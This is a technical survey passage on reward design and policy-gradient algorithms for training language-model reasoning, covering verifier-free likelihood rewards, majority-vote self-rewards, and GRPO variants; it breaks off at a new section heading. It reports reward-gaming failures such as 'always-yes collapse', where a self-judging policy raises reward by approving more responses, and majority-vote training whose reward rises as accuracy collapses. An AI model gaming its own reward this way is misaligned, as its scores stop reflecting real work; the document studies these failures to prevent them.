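Sometimes a trusted answer exists but no program can reliably recognise other ways of writing it. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the checker in such cases. Its method, VeriFree, lets the policy write its reasoning z, then replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer y*. The reward is the probability that the policy would have written y* after z, computed in one pass through the model.

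If only one answer string is correct, the average reward is the same as with an exact-match checker. Such a checker pays 1 when the policy's answer y equals y* and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid z}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

For a given piece of reasoning, every term in the sum is 0 except the one for y*, which leaves the probability of y*. Suppose this probability is 0.3. An exact-match checker would give a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, depending on which answer the policy sampled, while VeriFree always gives 0.3. The average reward is the same, but randomness in sampling the answer no longer adds noise to the update.

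The reward now depends on the policy's own parameters, which adds a second term to the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi(z\mid x) + \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term makes useful reasoning more likely. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer, more strongly when the reasoning already leads to that answer.

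The equality fails when an answer can take several forms. If the reference is "1/2" and the policy gives probability 0.3 to "1/2" and 0.6 to "0.5", its chance of being right is 0.9 but its reward is 0.3. Gupta and Joshi describe this as trading the false positives of a model-based verifier for the false negatives of exact match. The harm may be small in practice, since adding equivalent answers to the training data improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model only slightly.

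Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared VeriFree with training on verdicts from a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 46.9%, 63.5% and 67.2% with VeriFree, and 47.0%, 63.0% and 65.9% with the verifier. VeriFree therefore did about as well or better without keeping a second model in memory. The verifier's reward also included penalties for format and answer length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward source. The training data contained only answers of fewer than seven tokens, and the method depends on this restriction.

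### Longer answers: averages and logarithms

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unlikely token can make it very small. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If a slightly different context raises the first to 0.05, the product grows fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.03. The mean, which RLPR uses instead, rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

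RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.55 with reasoning and 0.40 without, the reward is 0.15. If the reasoning makes the reference answer less likely, the reward is 0. This avoids rewarding the policy for answers that are easy to guess from the question.

To test RLPR's reward, Yu and colleagues had people mark responses to 50 mathematical and 50 general prompts. They calculated how often a correct response scored higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so random scoring would give 0.5. On the general prompts, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a trained verifier 0.69, while RLPR's reward scored about 0.90 according to Gupta and Joshi. The benefit in training was much smaller. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.6% with RLPR, 52.6% with the rule-based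 checker and 52.0% with a trained verifier.

RLPR also beat VeriFree, which scored 49.4%, but Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree on a model that VeriFree's developers had not used. Their ablation is more informative. When they replaced the mean with the probability of the whole answer and kept longer answers in the data, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

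The mean token probability can also stay high when the policy misses a decisive word. If the meaning of a 20-token answer depends on the word "not", a policy that gives "not" zero probability loses at most 0.05 for that error. The policy predicts each later token from the reference's preceding words, including "not", so the later probabilities may still be high.

Another remedy is to take the logarithm of the probability. A 200-token answer with an average token probability of about 0.7 has a total probability of around 10⁻³¹. If better reasoning makes the answer a thousand times more likely, its probability is still practically 0, but the logarithm rises by 6.9. The drawback is that the reward has no lower limit, since it is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches 0.

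*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, using RLOO, which does not rescale small differences. The table gives accuracy on MATH, first when the model always picks its most likely next token ("greedy") and then when it samples.

| Reward | Llama, greedy | Llama, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Qwen, sampled |
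|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 0 or 1 | 42.7% | 41.4% | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 57.4% | 47.3% |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 56.8% | 44.2% |

The choice of reward hardly matters with greedy answers, but with sampled answers, models trained on the log-probability reward score 7 to 11 points lower than those trained on exact match. The log-probability reward is extremely low when the policy gives the correct answer almost no chance, so the policy learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling then picks the wrong ones more often. Spreading probability this way is useful if the developer wants the model's probabilities to reflect its uncertainty.

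On long answers, such as written proofs, the models learned almost nothing from the plain probability reward. The log-probability reward and the mean token probability, which stays between 0 and 1, both made the reference proofs more likely. A bounded reward can therefore work on long answers if it does not multiply hundreds of probabilities together.

But the models did not learn to reason about proofs with either reward. The Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and its results matched those of ordinary fine-tuning on the reference proofs without reasoning. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation, though they found that shorter reasoning was associated with a higher log-probability from the start. They also note that the results of an earlier study with about ten times as much training eventually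 beat fine-tuning. All these long-answer results measure how well a model predicts the reference text, which is a poor substitute for checking whether its own proofs are valid.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues also object that log-probability rewards give the gradient's second term a fixed weight of 1, so the policy learns to write the reference answer regardless of its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, training still pushes the policy to answer 6.

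### Agreement among the policy's own attempts

With no reference answer, a developer can compare a group of attempts at the same problem and treat the most common answer as correct. Each attempt scores 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if not. The method requires short answers that a program can compare. Gupta and Joshi review several studies of it, beginning with TTRL, which applied it to test problems without using their answers. On AIME 2024, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%.

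At the start of TTRL's training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the correct answer is 42 and eight attempts give 17, 17, 42, 5, 9, 23, 30 and 61. The majority answer is 17, so the two attempts that gave 17 wrongly get a 1 and the attempt that gave 42 wrongly gets a 0. The other five attempts are wrong and correctly get a 0, so five of the eight rewards are correct even though the majority answer is wrong. All eight rewards are correct whenever the majority answer is.

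TTRL's figures imply that when the majority answer was wrong, only a small share of the attempts had given it. If 63% of the labels and 8% of all rewards were wrong, then about 13% of the rewards in the mislabelled groups were wrong (0.08/0.63), assuming groups of equal size. The remaining attempts in those groups were spread over other wrong answers.

The method is less safe than the 92% makes it look, because the few wrong rewards have the most influence. In the example, GRPO reinforces only the wrong answer, 17. Each attempt that gave this answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and every other attempt, including the correct one, gets −0.58.

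If training continues until six attempts answer 17, one answers 42 and one answers 5, the average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.75, but only one reward in eight is still correct. Gupta and Joshi report that He et al. (2026) saw this pattern in one majority-vote run, where the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 updates while the reward kept rising. When He et al. trained on full-sized collections of problems, every reward they studied that came from the policy alone first strengthened the policy's existing preferences and eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 updates even in the most stable settings. In another study, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

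Sharpening helps on problems where the policy already favours the right answer and hurts on the rest. In one study, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. The reward contains no signal to stop sharpening, and a policy that always gives the same answer to a question gets the maximum reward. This may be why short runs on small sets can still look good.

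Average accuracy can stay level or rise despite the damage, as pass@1 did across three models in one of the studies, even though the models stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%.

### How much outside checking is enough?

In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, a fairly small amount of outside information prevented the collapse. JURY-RL, the proof-based system mentioned earlier, checks the majority answer in Lean before relying on it, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained on the true answers. Two other models also did as well as they did when trained on the true answers.

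Another approach is to obtain correct labels for some of the problems. Labeling 20% of them prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose at random. This makes sense if the harm comes from a limited set of confident but wrong majority answers, since labeling a randomly chosen problem will often confirm an answer that was already right.

Even a poor verifier can help if its influence is limited. In one study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Giving the accepted answers extra weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every rejected answer made the results worse. Methods that try to stabilise training without any outside signal only delayed its collapse.

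Dash and colleagues found a similar need when the policy marks its own checklists. When a frozen copy of the untrained policy served as judge, training neither helped nor hurt, and the IFEval score was 73.8% after 200 updates. When the judge was the policy itself, which changed with every update, the score fell to 55.1% by update 400. A model that both writes and judges responses can raise its reward by writing better ones or by approving more of them, and the training objective does not distinguish between the two. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse".

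The stabilised version, Soft-SVeRL, samples several verdicts from the policy on each checklist item. It also trains the policy as a judge, using examples with known correct verdicts and cases from the current run. It labels an item from the current run as met if at least 75% of the policy's verdicts are "yes" and as not met if at most 37.5% are, and leaves out the cases in between. It also penalises "yes" verdicts on responses that failed the checklist as a whole. With three verdicts per item and only the examples with known verdicts, the best score was 75.6%. Adding cases from the current run raised it to 76.3%, and eight verdicts per item raised it to 77.0%.

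These runs lasted only 100 updates, so they do not show that the method would remain stable for 400 updates, the period in which the unprotected version collapsed. Training with external judges reached 84% to 85%, but after 500 updates. Soft-SVeRL also relies on outside help, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists and the known verdicts had to come from a source other than the policy.

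## What does the training algorithm make of a right-or-wrong reward?

A right-or-wrong reward splits a group of G attempts into k correct and G − k wrong. The common algorithms all make the policy more likely to produce the correct attempts and less likely to produce the wrong ones, but they differ in how the size of this change depends on k. Over a whole training set, these differences can affect which problems the policy learns to solve and how varied its solutions remain.

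### The update from one group

Let sᵢ be the gradient of attempt i's log-probability, which is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. The group's update g is the average of these gradients, each multiplied by its attempt's advantage. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, reduced this average to a short formula for binary rewards.

The rewards have a mean of k/G and a standard deviation of

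$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ and each wrong one −(k/G)/σ. Let s̄₊ be the average direction of the correct attempts and s̄₋ that of the wrong ones. Correct attempts make up a share k/G of the group and wrong ones a share 1 − k/G, so

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{k}{G}\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma}(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

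The update points from the average wrong attempt towards the average correct one and is multiplied by σ. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. If the algorithm doesn't divide by σ, the multiplier is σ² instead. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this version, called Dr. GRPO, which also doesn't divide by the length of each response. RLOO's multiplier is σ² times the constant G/(G − 1).

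| Correct attempts out of 8 | GRPO (σ) | Dr. GRPO (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both methods push hardest when the group is evenly split between right and wrong answers. A group with one success gets 66% of that maximum under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO, so dividing by the standard deviation gives lopsided groups more weight than they would otherwise have, but still less than evenly split ones.

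Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the update, but this is exact only if s̄₊ − s̄₋ has the same length in every group, as it does in their one-parameter example. In a language model, the length varies. For example, when only one attempt is correct, s̄₊ is the direction of that attempt, including any parts unrelated to its success.

### What each method maximises

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, averaged the update over all the groups a policy could produce. They showed that several algorithms maximise an increasing function h of the success probability p, averaged over prompts. By the chain rule,

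$$\nabla_\theta\, h(p) = h'(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

so h′(p) is the weight that the algorithm gives to a small improvement in p.

The plain policy gradient follows ∇p, so h(p) = p and the weight is always 1. RLOO and Dr. GRPO only add a baseline, so they have the same objective up to a constant factor.

GRPO divides each advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. GRPO therefore weights the gradient of p by about 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2·arcsin√p.

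A third option is to train only on the correct samples by averaging their directions and skipping the prompt if there are none. Among correct responses, a response y appears with probability π(y)/p, so the average direction is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{\pi(y)}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\nabla_\theta\,\pi(y) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} = \nabla_\theta\log p$$

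The table compares the weights at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Maximises | Weight | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, RLOO, Dr. GRPO | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2·arcsin√p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Correct samples only, many attempts | log p | 1/p | 20 | 2.0 | 1.05 |

When the objective is log p, a small improvement on a problem the policy solves 5% of the time counts ten times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time. Under GRPO it counts 2.3 times as much, and so does the same improvement on a problem the policy solves 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues call GRPO's unequal weighting a question-level difficulty bias, and Dr. GRPO removes it.

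Davis and Recht also show how small changes to GRPO alter its objective. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the objective the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). GRPO programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant brings the objective closer to p.

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, chose log p on purpose. Their method, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward:

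$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{mean}(r)}$$

When k of the G attempts in a group are correct, the multiplier of s̄₊ − s̄₋ becomes (G − k)/G. With eight attempts, it is 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for seven, so the multiplier is largest when successes are rarest.

A finite group cannot reach log p exactly, because a prompt with no successes gives no update. Tajwar and colleagues prove that averaging over the correct samples among N attempts maximises

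$$\text{pass@}1 + \frac{\text{pass@}2}{2} + \dots + \frac{\text{pass@}N}{N}$$

which differs from log p only by a constant as N grows. At p = 0.05 and 16 attempts, the weight is about 11 instead of 20. More attempts therefore change the objective of MaxRL, whereas with the plain policy gradient they only reduce noise.

Tajwar and colleagues argue that log p is the principled choice. The standard way to train a model directly on correct labels is to maximise the log-probability of the label. The ordinary reinforcement-learning objective is only the first term of the sum above.

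Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p. With a single question, the functions all rank policies in the same order. With many questions and a sufficiently flexible model, they all have the same optimum, a policy that always answers correctly. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between two standard losses for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task.

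Their argument is about where training would end if it reached the optimum, and they accept that h may affect the path there. Real runs stop while many problems remain unsolved, and an update for one problem also changes the policy's behaviour on others. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the weights matter.

### Groups that produce no update

When k is 0 or G, σ is 0 and the group is silent. The probability of this is

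$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where the first term covers groups in which every attempt is correct and the second those in which every attempt is wrong. With eight attempts, the probability is about 66% at p = 0.05, the same at p = 0.95, and less than 1% at p = 0.5.

Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, to estimate how common silent groups are. For 215,608 of the problems, published data show how often Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts at each.

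| Attempts per group | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

The formula treats each observed success rate as the true p. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, close to the 44% in the table.

Bay and Yearick add that 11.2% of the problems give no training signal at any group size, because the model solved them in none or all of its 64 attempts, but 64 attempts are too few to show this. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of producing 64 failures in a row, so some of these problems would produce a group with both right and wrong answers if the model tried often enough.

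The 44% is also for a fixed model, and the share changes during training. As the policy improves, fewer groups contain only wrong answers, but more contain only right ones.

### How many attempts a prompt needs

Small groups weaken GRPO's update even when some of them are mixed. Bay and Yearick calculated the average σ over all possible groups of a given size and divided it by its large-group value, √(p(1 − p)). With eight attempts, the result is 93% at p = 0.5 but only 54% at p = 0.05. To reach 95%, a group needs 11 attempts at p = 0.5, 36 at p = 0.1 and 69 at p = 0.05. For a shortfall of ε, the required size is roughly

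$$G \approx \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\, p(1-p)}$$

although this underestimates the number for very hard and very easy prompts. At p = 0.05 and ε = 0.05 it gives 53.

A developer needs 69 attempts only when trying to get close to GRPO's large-group objective. Dr. GRPO's average update is (1 − 1/G) times the gradient of p at every difficulty, so reducing the group size G makes the update noisier but doesn't change the objective. A developer who wants most groups to contain a success still needs large groups for hard prompts. At p = 0.05, a group needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

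Small groups also remove much of the difficulty bias. Compared with Dr. GRPO, GRPO with large groups more than doubles the emphasis on a prompt at p = 0.05 relative to one at p = 0.5. With eight attempts per prompt, it increases that relative emphasis by only about a third. Bay and Yearick found a similar pattern across Big-Math. In large groups, prompts with p below 0.1 or above 0.9 would account for 24.7% of the total push under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with eight attempts per prompt, the figures were 17.0% and 14.3%.

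*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, in which successes on hard prompts get too little credit and successes on easy prompts get too much. Only mixed groups produce an update, and a mixed group of eight has an observed success rate of at least 12.5%, even if the true rate is 5%. A correct attempt in such a group therefore gets a GRPO advantage of at most 2.65, while a very large group would give it 4.36. Dividing by the standard deviation does not correct this. For Dr. GRPO, however, the errors cancel out over all groups, including those that produce no update, because its average update is always proportional to the gradient of p.

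### Filtering out silent groups

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, describe a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that discards silent groups. Its filter, which they call dynamic sampling, works in three steps:

1. The program generates 16 attempts for each prompt in a batch.
2. It discards every group in which all attempts are correct or all are wrong.
3. It draws more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups, and only then updates the policy.

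Without the filter, each batch contains fewer useful groups as the policy learns to solve more prompts on every attempt, and the updates become noisier.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO and added their changes one at a time. Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024. Four changes to clipping, the loss and the treatment of overlong responses raised this to 42%, and the filter raised it to 50%. That eight-point gain was the largest of any step, but the filter was added last, so the experiment does not show how much it would improve plain GRPO.

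The filter requires more attempts per update. If 44% of groups provide no learning signal, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many prompts. According to *DAPO*, total training time hardly changed, partly because the policy needed fewer updates and partly because the longest responses in a batch account for most of the generation time.

A group whose attempts all get the same reward contributes nothing to GRPO's update, whether or not the filter discards it. For a given policy, the filter therefore leaves the direction of the average update unchanged, but it puts more useful groups into each update. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for biasing training towards problems of medium difficulty, a criticism that applies just as much to ordinary GRPO with a fixed group size. *Reinforce-Ada* gives harder prompts more attempts, which does change how often those prompts contribute.

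### Does dividing by the standard deviation change the results?

The original test of Dr. GRPO leaves this question open. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems and found that Dr. GRPO kept the model's accuracy while making its wrong responses much shorter. But Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. That division favours long wrong answers, so removing it probably explains why they became shorter.

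A comparison of GRPO with RLOO comes closer to isolating the effect of the division. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, trained two DeepSeek models with both methods and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO averaged 47.1% and RLOO 46.2% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 57.4% and RLOO 57.0%. Nearly all the gap at the smaller size comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. In these results, the division made little difference to average accuracy.

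The division may matter more on other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that dropping it raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score by 0.06, in a setting where two competing methods score about 0.67. The task was to express uncertainty accurately, so the result may not apply to solving problems.

Bay and Yearick found a larger effect in the opposite direction, but in a simulation. They gave each of 6,000 prompts its own one-parameter policy and trained all of them for 150 steps. The average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts rose to 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Larger steps may explain part of the gap, since σ is never more than 0.5 and GRPO's division by it at least doubles every step. Training on one simulated prompt also cannot improve success on another, as it can when a single language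 model is trained on many problems.

### Results from maximising log p

Tajwar and colleagues tested MaxRL on ImageNet classification, where each image has one correct label and a program can calculate the gradient of log p exactly. With enough samples, MaxRL came close to matching training with the exact gradient. The plain policy gradient, even with a baseline, made almost no progress from its low starting accuracy.

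They then trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve mazes, using a million different ones. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 attempts beat GRPO with 128.

When a 360-million-parameter model was trained on a fixed set of GSM8K problems, MaxRL improved it more slowly at first than GRPO or RLOO did. With GRPO and RLOO, the model's pass@1 peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook both after about 30 passes and continued to improve. Pass@k fell sharply with GRPO and RLOO, and only MaxRL consistently kept it above the untrained model's level.

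Tests with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters are more relevant to current practice. After 1,000 updates on about 50,000 mathematics problems, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's on four benchmarks. Its pass@k was better than both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, sampling was 2.3 to 19.2 times more efficient. MaxRL's advantage was therefore mainly in coverage, the range of problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

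### How training can lose rare solutions

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives one explanation for the loss of coverage. Suppose a policy solves a problem by a common method in 45% of attempts and by a rare one in 5%. If the correct answers in a mixed group all use the common method, training reinforces that method. Because probabilities must sum to one, the rare method can become less likely even though it is correct.

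Let τ be the probability of the rare method. A group of G attempts produces an update without containing the rare method with probability

$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that no attempt uses the rare method. The other two subtract the chance of a silent group, in which every attempt succeeds by the common method or every attempt fails. In the example, the resulting probability is 45% for 2 attempts, 66% for 8 and 19% for 32. The risk is greatest for medium-sized groups, which many developers use, because very small groups are often silent and large groups usually include the rare method.

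Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO at five group sizes. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, 2 attempts | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, 4 attempts | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, 32 attempts | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, 8 attempts | 38.6% | 70.3% |

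As the explanation predicts, pass@1 rises with group size, while pass@256 falls as groups grow to 8 attempts and then recovers. But the lack of updates from groups with identical rewards cannot alone explain the result with 2 attempts, because that model ended up with better coverage than it had before training.

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − k/G)^γ, which reduces the weight of prompts that the policy already solves often. The developer chooses γ, and 0.5 worked best in most of the tests. In large groups, γ = 0.5 changes GRPO's weight from 1/√(p(1 − p)) to 1/√p, which is about 4.5 at p = 0.05 and 1.0 at p = 0.95. F-GRPO therefore keeps GRPO's emphasis on hard prompts and drops its emphasis on easy ones.

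With 8 attempts per prompt, F-GRPO raised pass@256 by 6.2 points and pass@1 slightly. It improved pass@256 in all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms, by 3.9 points on average.

Simpler changes recovered much of the same loss. Lowering GRPO's learning rate by about a third gave a pass@256 of 69.2%, and adding a KL penalty gave 72.0%, but both had a lower pass@1 than F-GRPO. On tasks unlike the training problems, the lower learning rate helped much less, reaching 57.9% compared with 63.3% for F-GRPO.

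GRPO can lower pass@k even when there are no rarer solutions to lose. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes for which they accepted only one path. Pass@k still fell during GRPO training, which means that the model had become less able to solve some mazes at all. F-GRPO reduced this decline too.

### Which problems should training favour?

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares weightings on models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. One family, called Power α, multiplies Dr. GRPO's advantage by (1 − k/G)^(α−1). This makes the push on a prompt roughly proportional to p(1 − p)^α, which peaks at p = 1/(1 + α). Setting α to 1 gives Dr. GRPO, with its peak at p = 1/2, and setting α to 2 moves the peak to p = 1/3.

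The position of this peak affects how much extra attempts help after training. Over many problems, the failure rate often follows a power law:

$$1 - \text{pass@}k \propto k^{-b}$$

A larger b means each additional attempt reduces the failure rate more. Before reinforcement learning, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model had a b of 0.39 on SWE-bench Verified, so doubling the number of attempts cut its failure rate by about 24%. Dr. GRPO lowered b to 0.34, so doubling the attempts cut the failure rate by 21%. Power α with α = 2 kept b at 0.39, and MaxRL lowered it to 0.37.

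Decugis and colleagues attribute the decline to the many problems with success rates below 0.5. The easier of these are closer to the peak of Dr. GRPO's weighting, so they improve faster and the hardest fall behind. To test this, the researchers used the weighting and the current success rates to predict how far apart easy and hard problems would move. For Dr. GRPO they predicted a stretch of 1.19, where 1 means equal progress, and measured 1.23.

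However, the model improved from 44% to 77% on SWE-bench tasks it had never trained on, and from 44% to 74% on its training tasks. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from skills that transfer between tasks, rather than from each prompt's own weight.

A fixed focus on hard problems becomes less useful later in training, when many of the unsolved problems are faulty or too hard for the policy. Decugis and colleagues propose FADE, which keeps the peak at the policy's current average success rate. When a quarter of the policy's attempts succeed, α is 3, and α falls as the policy improves. FADE also gives wrong attempts more weight when the policy's choice of words becomes too predictable.

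The table gives results on LiveCodeBench v6. The 32-billion-parameter model is Meta's CWM.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@100 | CWM 32B, pass@1 | CWM 32B, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 52.2% | 37.5% | 69.0% |
| Plain policy gradient, no baseline | 29.4% | 55.8% | – | – |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4% | 62.5% | 62.0% | 83.7% |
| Power α, α = 2 | 40.3% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 82.9% |
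| FADE | 40.7% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 85.3% |

FADE has the highest score in every column, but its pass@1 lead over Dr. GRPO, the main baseline, shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.1 with the larger model. The 1.1-point lead is smaller than the reported standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6 points, which reflect randomness in sampling answers but not in training. The comparison leaves out plain GRPO, so these results do not show what dividing by the rewards' standard deviation would have done.

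The plain policy gradient and Dr. GRPO both maximise p, yet their pass@1 scores differ by 8 points. Dr. GRPO's baseline made a larger difference than any reweighting in the table.

When Decugis and colleagues tested code-trained models on mathematics, the best weighting also varied between models. Compared with Dr. GRPO, Power α with α = 2 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 37.9% to 41.8%, but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's from 58.4% to 41.2%.

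## Does it matter what range the reward covers?

Many projects give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Others use +1 and −1, and *Tulu 3* used 10 and 0. If r is the 0/1 reward, the −1/+1 reward is 2r − 1 and the 0/10 reward is 10r, so all three carry the same information. They train a policy differently only where the algorithm compares the reward with something that does not change with it, such as a fixed penalty.

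### What the baseline and the division remove

Suppose a developer replaces every reward rᵢ in a group with a·rᵢ + b, where a is positive. The group's mean r̄ becomes a·r̄ + b and its standard deviation grows by the factor a, so GRPO's advantage is

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a\,\mathrm{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Both a and b cancel out. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts but doesn't divide, so b cancels out and a remains. The table gives the weights on wrong and correct attempts when two of eight are correct.

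| Reward, wrong / correct | No baseline | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0 / +1 | −0.29 / +0.86 | −0.58 / +1.73 |
| −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | −0.57 / +1.71 | −0.58 / +1.73 |
| 0 / 10 | 0 / +10 | −2.86 / +8.57 | −0.58 / +1.73 |

GRPO does this calculation separately for each group, so it also cancels differences in reward scale between prompts. If a developer sets the reward at 3 for solving a hard problem and 1 for solving an easy one, the difference has no effect under GRPO, but under RLOO it triples the hard problem's advantages.

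### What the optimiser does with a larger gradient

With plain gradient descent, RLOO on 0/10 rewards would take steps ten times as large as on 0/1 rewards. Most language-model training instead uses Adam, an optimiser that sets the step size for each parameter separately. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

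where η is the learning rate and ϵ a tiny constant. Rewards ten times as large multiply both m and √v by ten, so the step hardly changes. Adam can't cancel differences between prompts, because it sees only their combined gradient.

Gradient clipping is the main exception. Before passing the gradient to Adam, the training program usually shortens it if its length exceeds a limit, often 1. Suppose two batches have gradients of length 0.2 and 0.6 when rewards are 0 or 1. Neither reaches the limit, so the second batch has three times the influence of the first. If rewards are 0 or 10 instead, the lengths are 2 and 6, and clipping reduces both to 1, so the batches have equal influence.

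Clipping can also hide instability. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its earlier attempts, weighting each one to correct for the change in the policy. The gradients kept growing, but the model still did well with the usual limit of 1 on the weights. When they raised the limit to 100 and used data with 60% wrong attempts, the share of bad solutions rose from 12% before training to 31%. They changed the limit and the data together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the limit.

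PPO's clipping limits the probability ratio ρ instead of the gradient, so multiplying the advantage by ten doesn't change the value of ρ at which the gradient becomes zero.

### A missing or unfinished baseline

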